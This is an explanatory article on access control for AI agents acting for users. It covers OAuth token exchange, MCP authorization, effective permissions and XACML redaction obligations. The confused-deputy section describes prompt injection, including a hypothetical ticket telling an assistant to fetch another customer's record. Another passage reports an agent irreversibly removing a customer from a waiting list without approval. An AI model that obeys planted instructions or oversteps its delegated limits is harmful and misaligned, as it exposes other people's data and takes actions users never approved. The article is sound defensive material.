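# Access control and field-level redaction for AI agents acting on behalf of people

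## What changes when an agent uses a person's access

Access control determines who may read or change which information. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal stated in ordinary language, choosing tools and acting on what they return. An agent asked to work with someone's email, files or business records can do little without some of that person's access. Limiting an agent to the right amount of access is harder than limiting earlier software, although most of the mechanisms for doing so are decades old, as are several of the ways they fail.

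### From a sentence to a record

Suppose Dana, who manages a support team, asks an assistant to summarise the open tickets for customer 4412. Her company's support system keeps one record per customer. Along with the tickets, this record contains an email address and a national identity number that the company once needed for a credit check.

| Part of the request | Value |
|---|---|
| Sponsoring user (the person the agent acts for) | Dana, support manager |
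| Agent | `ticket-assistant`, with an identity of its own |
| Action | read |
| Resource | record of customer 4412 |
| Fields the summary needs | name, plan, ticket text |
| Fields it does not need | email, national identity number |

The host, the software that runs the agent, sends Dana's sentence to the language model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as `read_customer(id=4412)`. The host executes the call, and the support system, which is the backend here, returns the record without its database ever receiving Dana's sentence. The host adds the record to the model's input, and the model either writes the summary or produces another call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), describes the same cycle.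 The cycle can run many times for one request, as *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* points out, a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that gives tools and data sources a common interface. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

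Unless something removes fields from the record on its way back to the agent, the whole record enters the model's input before the model starts writing the summary. If the model runs on another company's servers, the identity number has then left Dana's company, whether or not the summary mentions it. Telling the model to leave the number out of its answer doesn't prevent this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats reading a record and passing its contents to a hosted service as separate permissions, so having the first does not grant the second.

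### Deciding who may read what

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. Dana is a principal, and the assistant should be one too, with authority that the system can identify, limit and record separately from hers. Authentication means verifying who is making a request, and authorisation means granting access to particular information. An agent can therefore prove its identity and still not be authorised to read record 4412.

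When the assistant calls the support system, it presents an access token, a short-lived credential that shows what its holder may do. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `tickets.read`. A scope like this doesn't specify which customer the request concerns, what task prompted it, or how many records would be too many. Surapani and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary scopes such as `email.send`.

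The agent's request itself has to be examined, so an enforcement point intercepts it and passes the details to a policy engine, which is software that decides access requests from written rules. In the simplest form, the details are the person, the agent, the action and the record (Dana, `ticket-assistant`, read, record 4412), and the engine answers allow or deny. Some engines can also attach an instruction to an "allow", such as removing a field. The enforcement point then carries out the answer.

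There are several common ways to write access rules. Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs, so Dana may read customer records because she is a support manager. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) defines attribute-based access control as comparing attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. Such a rule might let managers read records from their own region during working hours. Relationship-based access control bases permissions on how people and things are connected. For example, Dana may read record 4412 because her team looks after that account.

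Each of these sample rules would let Dana open the record and would release all of it. None of them mentions the assistant. An attribute-based rule could, but only if the request shows that an agent is calling, which it doesn't when the agent has logged in as Dana. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes giving agents one's own credentials as a practice that has quickly become common, and warns of the resulting gap in accountability.

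Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial also lists design principles, and work on agents relies heavily on two of them. Least privilege means that every user and program should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. This requires a dependable way to identify the source of each request, and it makes reusing the result of an earlier check suspect, because the authority behind it may have changed. For Dana's assistant, the system must check access at each tool call, however recently she signed in.

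### Where an agent strains the rules

To apply least privilege, somebody has to know what the job requires. A developer can usually list what conventional software needs by reading its code. But an agent composes its sequence of calls while it runs, as Zhou and Zhang stress, and different routes to the same goal can touch different data. Dana's assistant might open record 4412 directly, search every ticket for the customer's name, or look into related accounts to make sense of a complaint. Each route could produce a decent summary, but each needs different permissions.

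In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues observe that what counts as least privilege changes as the work proceeds. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Granting broad access in advance avoids the question but gives up least privilege. Asking the user to approve each new need formally follows the principle, but Bucci and colleagues expect people to start clicking "OK" without much thought.

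A report from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, describes an agent that completed its user's task in an unplanned way, by removing another customer from a waiting list. The run was a success if judged only by the task, but the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not undo it.

A separate difficulty is that an agent can open far more records than a person would. Suppose Dana's role lets her open every customer record in the company. That may have been tolerable for years, partly because she only opened the records somebody had asked her about. Her limited time helped restrict what she saw, though no policy mentioned it. An agent with the same role can open every record in an afternoon, perhaps because a broad search looked like the quickest way to find one ticket. NIST notes that agents can far surpass people in speed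 and scale, and that overly broad, role-based entitlements were a problem well before agents arrived. Combining records raises further questions, which Booth and colleagues also leave open, about how sensitive the combined data is and whether the user may see it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its notice about the guidance, CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, tells organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. It is harder to decide how narrow the access should be for a task like Dana's.

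### The confused deputy

The remaining problem comes from what the agent reads. Record 4412 contains ticket text written by the customer. The example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, helps show why this matters for permissions.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX, and anyone running it could name a file to receive debugging output. So that the compiler could also save statistics on language use in SYSX, the engineers gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing file was there too. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed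 the write, and the billing information was lost.

The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, so the user could reach it by giving the compiler its name. Security people now call a program a confused deputy when another party induces it to misuse its legitimate authority.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could block writes outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could block all writes to SYSX, but someone with proper access might want a file there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. He concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the person running it, and had no way to specify which should apply to a given write. The team added a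 system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and proves the right to use it. With capabilities, the user hands over a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and someone without access to the billing file has no ticket for it. Bucci and colleagues also attribute the flaw to one party designating a resource that is then opened with another party's permission.

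Suppose customer 4412 writes in a ticket that any assistant reading it should also fetch record 4413 and paste the contents into its reply. Dana is allowed to read record 4413, so an assistant running with all of her access can read it too. If the model follows the instruction, the customer has used Dana's authority, much as the Tymshare user used the compiler's.

This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in data and follows it as if it were an instruction. The name dates from 2022. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, reproduced an example by Riley Goodside, who asked the model to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a taunt, which the model followed. The attack is indirect when the attacker has no direct access to the system and plants the text where the system will later read it, as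 with the ticket. Prompt injection is still a problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the compiler comparison but argues that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. In SQL injection, attackers typed database commands into web forms. Developers can fix that weakness properly because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such boundary, because everything in its input is text from which it predicts more text. Training a model to give priority to its instructions, or marking which passages are data, only makes a successful attack less likely.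 He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and emphasizes ordinary, non-AI safeguards around it.

Capabilities still help with part of the problem. If Dana's request gave the assistant a ticket for record 4412 only, the assistant could not open anything else, even if it followed the injected sentence. The ticket would not prevent misuse of record 4412 itself.

David C also cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. If the assistant followed this rule strictly, it could see only what customer 4412 may see. This would protect the other customers, but it would not withhold the email address or the identity number, because those belong to customer 4412. The assistant also probably couldn't show Dana her team's internal notes on the account.

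### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Standards, drafts and system papers describe what a message contains and which component must act on it. They can show that a mechanism for withholding the identity number exists and what it depends on, but not that Dana's company has installed it or that it works under attack. Surapani and colleagues separate published standards from draft specifications, and evaluated systems from conceptual papers, so that readers do not give them equal weight.

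A proof covers every case within its assumptions, which testing cannot do. It might show that no helper agent ever ends up with more authority than Dana gave the first one. But the proof may no longer apply if the assumptions stop being true. Hardy insists that the compiler's code for writing output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler a new licence. A proof about the original program would have remained valid, but it would not have prevented the loss of the billing file.

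Experiments measure how often a given model, on given tasks and under given attacks, reads or discloses something it should not. With a proper comparison, they can also show what a particular control contributes. The figures may not hold for the next model or for an attacker who adapts to the defence. Zhou and Zhang add that tests should examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as how the agent behaves. For example, an assistant might ignore the identity number in a hundred trials even though it could have read it in every one.

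Field observation, which includes measurements of deployed systems, surveys and incident reports, shows what organisations run and which failures happen outside a laboratory. The Australian waiting-list case shows that an agent has taken a harmful shortcut in real use. It does not show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Incident reports in general also miss failures that nobody noticed.

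## How a person's permissions are delegated to an agent

Dana's assistant has to present a credential to the support system before it can read record 4412. Her company could let the assistant use her credential, give it a token that names both Dana and the assistant, or give it its own identity and permissions. The choice affects which rules the support system can apply and whose name appears in its log.

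### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent that uses Dana's credential is impersonating her, because the support system can't distinguish the agent from her. Older software may leave no alternative, since it may support only employee accounts. Impersonation uses the permissions Dana already has, so nobody has to rewrite the support system. It also doesn't require giving the agent her password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard for swapping one token for another, allows impersonation to be limited in scope or duration, or to a single use. But when an agent impersonates Dana, the support system can't apply rules about assistants, and its log names only Dana.

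Delegation gives the assistant part of Dana's authority while keeping both identities visible. This suits her request for a summary because what the assistant may read should depend on who is asking, so a manager from another region should get different records from the same assistant. The company can also write rules for the assistant itself, for example to stop it exporting records that Dana could export by hand. But delegation requires both the server that issues tokens and the support system to support tokens that identify two parties.

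An agent with its own identity makes more sense for unattended work. Suppose the company wants a count of overdue tickets every night. Dana isn't there to approve anything, and the job should keep running when she goes on holiday or leaves the company. An administrator can give the reporting agent an account that reads only ticket dates. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton, Steele and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this across companies. The platform that hosts the agents confirms each agent's identity. Once an outside service is set up to trust the platform, it can issue tokens without an administrator registering every agent. The proposal covers only agents acting for themselves, not on behalf of a user.

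This arrangement becomes risky when people can ask the agent questions. If the reporting agent can read tickets from every region and Dana can ask it anything, she may learn what is in tickets she can't open herself. Hardy's compiler had the same problem because it had its own licence and took requests from people with fewer permissions.

| Arrangement | Who the support system sees | Best suited to | Main weakness |
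|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Dana | Older systems that recognise only employees | Rules and logs can't tell the assistant from Dana |
| Delegation | Dana and `ticket-assistant` | Work that a person has asked for | Token issuer and support system must both handle two identities |
| Own identity | The agent | Unattended work | The agent may tell users things they couldn't open themselves |

A single agent can use different arrangements for different tools. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026), a consultancy's account of building on Google's cloud, describes choosing the arrangement separately for each server. The agent uses a token issued on the employee's behalf for one query and its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The backend sends email only after approval.

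### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is a framework that lets one application use another on a person's behalf without learning the person's password. Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that anyone who has connected an outside application to their calendar has probably used it. The program that requests access is the client, which in Dana's case is the host. An authorization server issues the tokens. The resource server, here the support system, holds the data and accepts the tokens.

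Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a client trade tokens it already has for one that suits the next service. For Dana's request, it could work as follows.

1. Dana signs in, and the host receives a token that represents her. This will be the subject token.
2. The host obtains a token that represents `ticket-assistant`. This will be the actor token.
3. The host sends both to the authorization server, names the support system as the target and asks for the scope `tickets.read`.
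4. The authorization server validates the tokens and consults its policy. Dana's token may include a field called `may_act`, which names a party that is allowed to act for her.
5. The authorization server issues a new token, and the host presents it to the support system with the tool call.

The new token will often be a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of statements, called claims, that the issuer usually signs. Decoded, the one for Dana's assistant might look like this:

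```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "support-system",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "tickets.read",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "act": { "sub": "ticket-assistant" }
}
```

The `iss` claim names the issuer, and `aud` names the service that should accept the token. The `sub` claim names the subject, Dana, whose authority the token carries. The actor claim, `act`, names the party acting for her. The two long numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds, five minutes apart. An impersonation token could be identical but without the `act` claim. Neither token mentions customer 4412 or holds back the identity number.

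Now suppose that one of the tickets is in Portuguese, and the assistant passes the job of fetching and translating it to another agent. This creates a delegation chain, which runs from Dana through both agents to the support system. After another exchange, `sub` is still Dana, but the actor claim has a second one nested inside it:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "translation-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "ticket-assistant" }
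}
```

The outermost entry identifies the agent making the current call, and deeper entries identify earlier agents. Jones and colleagues treat those earlier entries as information only and forbid the receiving service to use them in access decisions. So if the company doesn't trust `ticket-assistant` with attachments, the support system can't refuse the translation agent access to them on the grounds that `ticket-assistant` passed it the job. The authorization server has to leave attachments out of the new token's scope during the exchange.

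Companies that want to rely on the chain also lack common rules for it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but doesn't define how successive servers should preserve, extend or validate the chain. They propose six profiles, some of which disclose the whole chain and others only part. McGuinness (2026) proposes in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* that each new actor sign its own step, which matters mostly for the audit record.

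### What the standard leaves optional

Every exchange needs a subject token, but the actor token is optional. If the host sends only Dana's token, Jones and colleagues say delegation is impossible, and their example of such a request produces an impersonation token. If the host sends both tokens, the result may still be impersonation, because the authorization server decides whether the new token names both parties.

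The standard also doesn't require a new token to carry less authority than the old one. A client may ask for a particular scope, and the standard suggests using scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse. But in both of the longer examples in its appendix, the issued token has the same scopes as the subject token. A proof that authority cannot grow along a chain therefore has to assume that the authorization server enforces attenuation, the rule that each step of a delegation may reduce authority but never increase it.

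A token can also grant more access than the client needs, because when a client requests several scopes at several services in one token, every scope applies at every service. Suppose the host needs to read from the support system, the billing system and the email archive, but export from only one of them. If it requests `read` and `export` for all three in one token, the token carries six permissions, two of which let the assistant export data it was only supposed to read. Jones and colleagues advise clients to limit the number of services they request, and the server can reject a request that covers too many.

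The standard lets the implementers of each deployment decide whether a client must authenticate before exchanging a token. If authentication isn't required, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

The standard leaves these choices open because it defines a basic request and response for many kinds of system. It places its trust model and the security properties of the tokens out of scope. As a result, readers can learn little about how a vendor limits agents from its claim to support token exchange. Two companies could both follow the standard while one issues five-minute tokens that name the agent and the other issues hour-long tokens that look exactly like Dana's.

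### Proposals written for agents

Several recent drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, are meant to fill the gaps that token exchange leaves for agents. Anyone can submit a draft, and an individual draft has no formal standing. A draft lasts at most six months unless its authors renew it.

Token exchange starts when the client already has a token for Dana, so it doesn't cover how the client got the token or whether she agreed to this particular agent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) starts from an ordinary OAuth sign-in and adds the agent to it. If the host tries to read the record without a token, or with one that has too little scope, the support system refuses. The host then asks for Dana's consent by sending her browser to the authorization server with a parameter called `requested_actor`, which names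 `ticket-assistant`. If she agrees, the server issues a single-use code tied to her, the host and the assistant.

The host then exchanges the code for an access token and must include an `actor_token` that authenticates the assistant. The server checks that the assistant is the agent Dana approved, so a different agent can't use her consent. The resulting token must have an `act` claim, which token exchange doesn't require.

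The draft is less strict about the consent itself. According to its summary, the user consents explicitly, but the detailed rules state only that the server "MAY" display a consent screen, so the screen is optional. The draft also doesn't specify how an agent obtains its actor token, although it describes that step as critical to security. The last version dates from August 2025, and the IETF's status page lists the draft as expired and archived.

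*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) covers what the token contains. Many systems identify the calling agent by the client's registration, which fails when several agents share one registration. Dana's company might run `ticket-assistant` and an invoicing agent from the same desktop application, and both would appear to the support system as the same client. The profile uses separate fields for the registered application (`client_id`), the person (`sub`) and the agent (`act.sub`). Another field, `sub_profile`, shows whether a party is a person, an agent or some other kind of software.

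A receiving service would then base its decision on the pair, Dana and `ticket-assistant`, including whether the agent may act for Dana. McGuinness's draft standardises how tokens express the pair and leaves the policy to each deployment. Its first version appeared on 30 April 2026 with an expiry date of 1 November 2026.

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta (2026), is a more ambitious proposal. It combines existing OAuth extensions and companion drafts, and makes a written policy the main limit on the agent. The policy is in Rego, a language for access rules, and can express conditions that a scope can't, such as allowing purchases only up to $50. For Dana, it could allow reading only when the customer number is 4412. The resource server runs the policy each time the agent calls.

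The token would also carry a signed record of what the user saw on the consent screen and how they confirmed it. If one agent delegates to another, the authorization server would check that the new policy is a subset of the old one, and both the delegating agent and the server would sign the delegation. Support for delegation between agents is optional, but attenuation would be compulsory in any deployment that uses it.

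Liu and colleagues trust the agent's ordinary code but not the language model that chooses its actions. A user-approved policy still limits what the model can do after a prompt injection. However, the agent submits that policy. If it proposes access to every customer and Dana clicks "approve", the server will enforce a bad policy. The consent record would prove what she saw, but not that she understood it.

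The authors also acknowledge practical drawbacks. Policies, evidence and chains can make a token too large for the part of a web request that normally carries it. The text Dana approved may contain personal data, which then travels with the token into other systems' logs, and the list of agents can reveal how a company organises its work. Flanagan (2026) asks in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* what identifying an agent means for the person behind it, a question she took away from the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. A company might keep the full chain in its own records and give outside services only what they need.

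The Liu draft expires on 7 January 2027. Like the other agent proposals here, it is an individual draft, not a standard. The number of proposals is part of the problem. According to minutes of an OAuth working group meeting on 1 June 2026 (IETF, 2026), a participant used Claude to find drafts on agents and delegation and counted 32 from the previous six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation. A proposed IETF charter lists "Complex Delegation" among the group's tasks, and the page for the July session (IETF, 2026) includes a presentation on use cases and gaps. Flanagan noted in October that the group's discussion of a proposal doesn't mean it has accepted the proposal.

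### Authorization in MCP

Much of this work will reach users through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), if agents continue to use it for their tools. An MCP server offers tools to agents, so Dana's company might put one in front of its support system. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the specification, makes authorization optional. Servers that offer it over the web should follow rules based on OAuth. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment, which is the group of settings the machine supplies to the program.

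In the web version, the host first calls the server without a token. The server refuses and indicates where to find the right authorization server. The host opens Dana's browser, she approves access, and the host receives a code that it exchanges for a token. It then includes the token in each request.

The specification requires the host to name the MCP server for which it wants the token, and requires that server to check that the token was meant for it. An MCP server may not accept or pass on tokens issued for other services. If Dana's token for the MCP server also worked at the billing system, a compromised MCP server could use it there. An MCP server that needs data from another system has to get a separate token, for example through token exchange.

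Under the specification, hosts should also request only the scopes they need, and they can add more later. Suppose the assistant starts with `tickets.read` and then calls a tool that requires `customers.read`. The server returns an error naming the missing scope. The host then requests both scopes together, because a new token with only `customers.read` would stop the assistant reading tickets. By the end of a long session, the assistant may hold every scope that any step has needed, and the procedure includes no way to give one back.

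In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements in the July revision and describes none as a new concept. One requires the host to check the name of the authorization server when it appears in a response, so that a reply from the wrong server doesn't pass as genuine. Others clarify how long-running agents should renew access and keep their earlier scopes. Many servers may not have caught up, a possibility Dhamsania (2026) raises for older ones in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*.

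None of these rules requires the token to name `ticket-assistant`, so an MCP server can follow the July specification in full and still be unable to apply a rule about Dana's assistant. *The New MCP Roadmap*, by the protocol's lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), says that authorization still assumes a person is approving access in a browser. It lists support for agents with their own identities, users who are absent, and narrower delegation to sub-agents as future work.

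Companies can already approve agents' access centrally instead of leaving it to each employee. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that does this through the company's identity provider, the system employees use to sign in. The extension became stable in June 2026, and Okta was the first identity provider to support it. An administrator enables an MCP server once, and employees get access according to their groups and roles. When an employee signs in, the host application obtains a signed statement of their identity and exchanges it for a token, without showing them a consent screen for each server.

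Carleton presents this as a remedy for repeated prompts and for access that depends on what each employee happened to approve. It also keeps employees from connecting personal accounts to work tools by mistake. But a role can allow more access than a task needs. The extension can establish that support managers may use the ticket server, while Dana's assistant needs only one customer's tickets. The identity statement also doesn't show who is acting for her. McGuinness notes that the underlying draft accepts an actor token but leaves the resulting `act` claim to later work.

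### The person who answers for an agent

A company also needs someone who is accountable for the agent itself. Suppose Omar, who runs the support tools, set up `ticket-assistant`, decides what it may connect to and must act if it misbehaves. Some organisations would call him its sponsor, a term easily confused with "sponsoring user", the person whose permissions the agent uses. For this request, Dana is the sponsoring user and Omar is the accountable sponsor.

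Omar answers for the assistant, but his permissions should have no effect on what it can read. Dana should still get her summary even if he isn't allowed to open customer records, and the assistant shouldn't gain access to payroll files just because he can read them. When Dana leaves the company, the access she delegated should end, but the assistant can go on working for other managers. When Omar leaves, the company has to switch the assistant off or find a new person to answer for it.

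The token for record 4412 names Dana and the assistant but has no claim for Omar, the assistant's sponsor, so the company needs a register that links each agent to its accountable sponsor. For the nightly report, which has no sponsoring user, the register may be the only way to find a responsible person. Never reusing an agent's identifier, as the Workload Authorization Grant proposal requires, helps prevent a new agent from inheriting permissions meant for an old one.

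### Working out the effective permission

When the assistant acts for Dana, it should be able to read only what her permissions, its own permissions and the task all allow. Written as sets, the effective permission is

$$E = U \cap A \cap T,$$

where *U* is what the user may do, *A* is what the agent may do and *T* is what the task requires.

Suppose the company has 50,000 customer records and limits Dana to the 12,000 in her region. It lets `ticket-assistant` read the records of the 8,000 customers with open tickets, across all regions, but never lets it read identity numbers. Of those 8,000, 1,900 are in Dana's region, including customer 4412.

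| Limits applied | Records | Fields in each | Total values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana only | 12,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Dana and the assistant | 1,900 | 4 | 7,600 |
| Dana, the assistant and the task | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The token in the earlier example provides the identities needed for the second row. A support system that reads both `sub` and `act` can look up both sets of permissions and allow only the overlap. A badly written system might instead allow a request if either party has permission, which would allow access to 18,100 records, including 6,100 that Dana can't read herself. With impersonation, the support system can apply only the first row, unless something in front of it imposes the other limits.

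Limiting an agent to the records its task needs requires a description of the task, which the scope `tickets.read` doesn't provide. A Rego policy that names record 4412 would provide one, as would the kind of capability Hardy preferred. Either could also limit which fields the agent can read, though many systems leave field limits to the policy engine.

Some jobs require an agent to read more than the intersection allows. Dana's company may want her to see the average response time in each region without letting her read other regions' tickets. The reporting agent couldn't calculate those averages if it were limited to her permissions. It makes more sense to let the agent read the ticket dates under its own identity and to control what it reports to her. The company then depends on that control, since Dana's permissions no longer restrict what the agent reads.

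Someone also has to turn "summarise the open tickets for customer 4412" into a limit that software can enforce. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a proposal to extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in. The design uses three tokens. One identifies the user, and another describes the agent's identity and properties. The third, a delegation token, links the two and sets out what the user has authorised the agent to do. A service can then check which user an agent is acting for and what it may do.

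The paper also proposes translating permissions that people express in ordinary language into structured access rules. A reviewer can examine those rules, and the system can enforce them without having a language model reinterpret Dana's sentence at every call. The translation can still go wrong. For example, "Customer 4412's tickets" might become a rule for all tickets that mention the number 4412. A reviewer could see that mistake in the rule before the agent starts, whereas an instruction in the model's input provides no equivalent rule to inspect. The paper proposes an architecture, so it can't show how often people would notice such a mistake.

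### Consent, expiry and revocation

Dana's consent is more informative when the screen names the agent, the data and the purpose. Asking her at every tool call would in theory give her the most control, but Bucci and colleagues' worry about people clicking "OK" applies here too. A single broad approval means fewer prompts but gives the assistant more access than most tasks need. A sensible compromise is to let the assistant read one customer's tickets during a task, and have it ask Dana again before it reads another customer's tickets or changes anything. Liu and colleagues add that consent can become stale, and recommend that deployments set a maximum age for evidence of consent.

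Short-lived tokens limit the damage when something goes wrong. If Dana withdraws her permission at 10:02, a token issued at 10:00 for five minutes might keep working until 10:05. With a one-hour token, the assistant could keep reading until 11:00. The support system can avoid this delay by checking with the authorization server that the token is still valid, but this requires an extra request.

A delegation chain can extend the gap between when a person revokes access and when that access ends. Suppose that at 10:01, before Dana changed her mind, the assistant exchanged its token for a one-hour token for the translation agent. Cancelling the assistant's token doesn't automatically cancel the new one. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the two tokens, and leave it to each implementation whether revoking the old token also revokes the new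 one. The authorization server could make each new token expire no later than the old one, or keep a record of the chain and cancel every token in it.

An assistant that works overnight may need a refresh token, a credential that the host can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The assistant can then keep its access long after a five-minute token would have expired. The MCP specification lets the authorization server withhold refresh tokens and requires hosts to keep them confidential. To end the assistant's access, the company has to cancel the refresh token as well.

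### Keeping credentials away from the model

Many access tokens work for whoever holds them, which is why Flanagan compares them to cash. Such a token shouldn't enter the language model's input. When the model produces `read_customer(id=4412)`, the host can add the token to the outgoing request. Text in a ticket may still lead the model to request record 4413, but the model can't reveal a token it has never received.

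This separation is weaker if the agent can run commands on the same machine. MCP servers that run locally take their credentials from the environment, and an agent with enough access to the machine might be able to read them. Running the server under a separate account or on another machine would help.

A company can also make stolen tokens less useful with Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an existing OAuth mechanism that ties a token to a cryptographic key. The client has to prove that it holds the key whenever it uses the token, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it. An injected instruction that causes the assistant to make a permitted call would still work, because the host would supply both a valid token and the proof. Soria Parra and Delimarsky plan to complete MCP's support for the mechanism, and want agent identities to replace pasted keys and long-lived tokens.

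## How an access decision carries obligations

Dana's request for a summary of customer 4412's tickets has no good yes-or-no answer. If the policy engine refuses access to the record, the assistant has no tickets to summarise. If the engine allows access, the assistant receives the national identity number along with the tickets.

The company could treat every field as a separate resource and have the engine decide access to each one. It could also attach instructions to a single "allow" decision. These instructions are called obligations, and the enforcement point must carry them out.

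### Permit, with instructions attached

The standards body OASIS gives the fullest rules for obligations in *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), which defines a language for access policies and a format for decisions. An XACML engine returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy matched the request) or Indeterminate (the engine couldn't decide, perhaps because of an error). It can add obligations to a Permit or a Deny, as well as advice, which the enforcement point may ignore.

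For Dana's assistant, the decision should be "permit, remove national identity number, mask email, log the access". XACML 3.0 writes this in XML, but a simplified version looks like this:

```json
{
  "decision": "Permit",
  "obligations": [
    { "do": "remove", "field": "national_id" },
    { "do": "mask", "field": "email" },
    { "do": "log", "user": "dana", "agent": "ticket-assistant" }
  ]
}
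```

The policy's author writes the obligations, and the engine fills in details such as Dana's name from the request. If the engine can't work out one of those details, the rule containing the obligation becomes Indeterminate, so the enforcement point never receives an incomplete obligation.

XACML standardises how a decision carries an obligation, but not what the obligation means. Version 3.0 defines no actions such as "remove" or "mask", so the policy's author and the enforcement point's developers have to agree on them. If the author expects "mask" to hide the whole address and the developers leave the domain visible, the engine cannot detect the difference.

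The September 2024 OASIS draft of XACML 4.0 merges obligations and advice into one element, with a flag to tell them apart. A policy author who mistakenly flagged a redaction as advice would make it optional.

### When the enforcement point can't comply

If a Permit carries an obligation to mask a field, an enforcement point that can remove fields but cannot mask them must usually deny access to the record. XACML lets it act on a Permit only if it understands every obligation and can and will carry them all out. However, the standard describes three types of enforcement point, and they behave differently.

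| Type | Permit, but it can't carry out an obligation | Deny, but it can't carry out an obligation | NotApplicable or Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Refuses access | Allows access | Undefined |
| Deny-biased | Refuses access | Refuses access | Refuses access |
| Permit-biased | Allows access | Allows access | Allows access |

The base type's surprising response to a Deny follows from the rule's wording, under which this type denies access "only if" it can discharge the obligations. A table in a message on an OASIS mailing list shows the same interpretation. If Dana's company attached "alert the security team" to refusals and the alert system went down, a base enforcement point could start letting requests through.

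The company should therefore use a deny-biased enforcement point. It should also check what a vendor means by XACML support, because the standard is inconsistent. Its background section states that every conforming enforcement point must deny access unless it can fulfil all the obligations, but its detailed rules allow the permit-biased type to grant access even when it cannot fulfil them.

The policy engine receives no report of what happens after its decision. A reply archived as OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Obligations* (2012) explains that when an enforcement point can't fulfill an obligation, it acts as if the engine had denied access, but the engine's decision is still Permit. The engine's log could therefore show that the assistant had access to a record it never received.

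### How obligations combine and get lost

Dana's company probably has more than one policy. Suppose its support policy permits managers to read records from their region, and its privacy policy permits assistants to read customer records, with obligations to remove the identity number and mask the email address. Either policy alone would produce a Permit.

XACML arranges rules and policies in a tree and passes an obligation up the tree only while the result at each level matches the final decision. An obligation from a policy that the engine didn't evaluate never reaches the enforcement point. Which obligations reach that point therefore depends on the combining algorithm, which turns several results into one.

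Under "deny-overrides", a single Deny overrides any Permit. The engine can't return Permit until it has checked every policy for a Deny, so it also collects the obligations from every policy that permits the request. Under "deny-unless-permit", the engine stops at the first Permit and may evaluate the policies in any order. The assistant gets a redacted record if the engine starts with the privacy policy, but also gets the identity number if it starts with the support policy. The standard notes that this algorithm can return different sets of obligations and recommends a deterministic one, such as "ordered-deny-overrides", where that is unacceptable.

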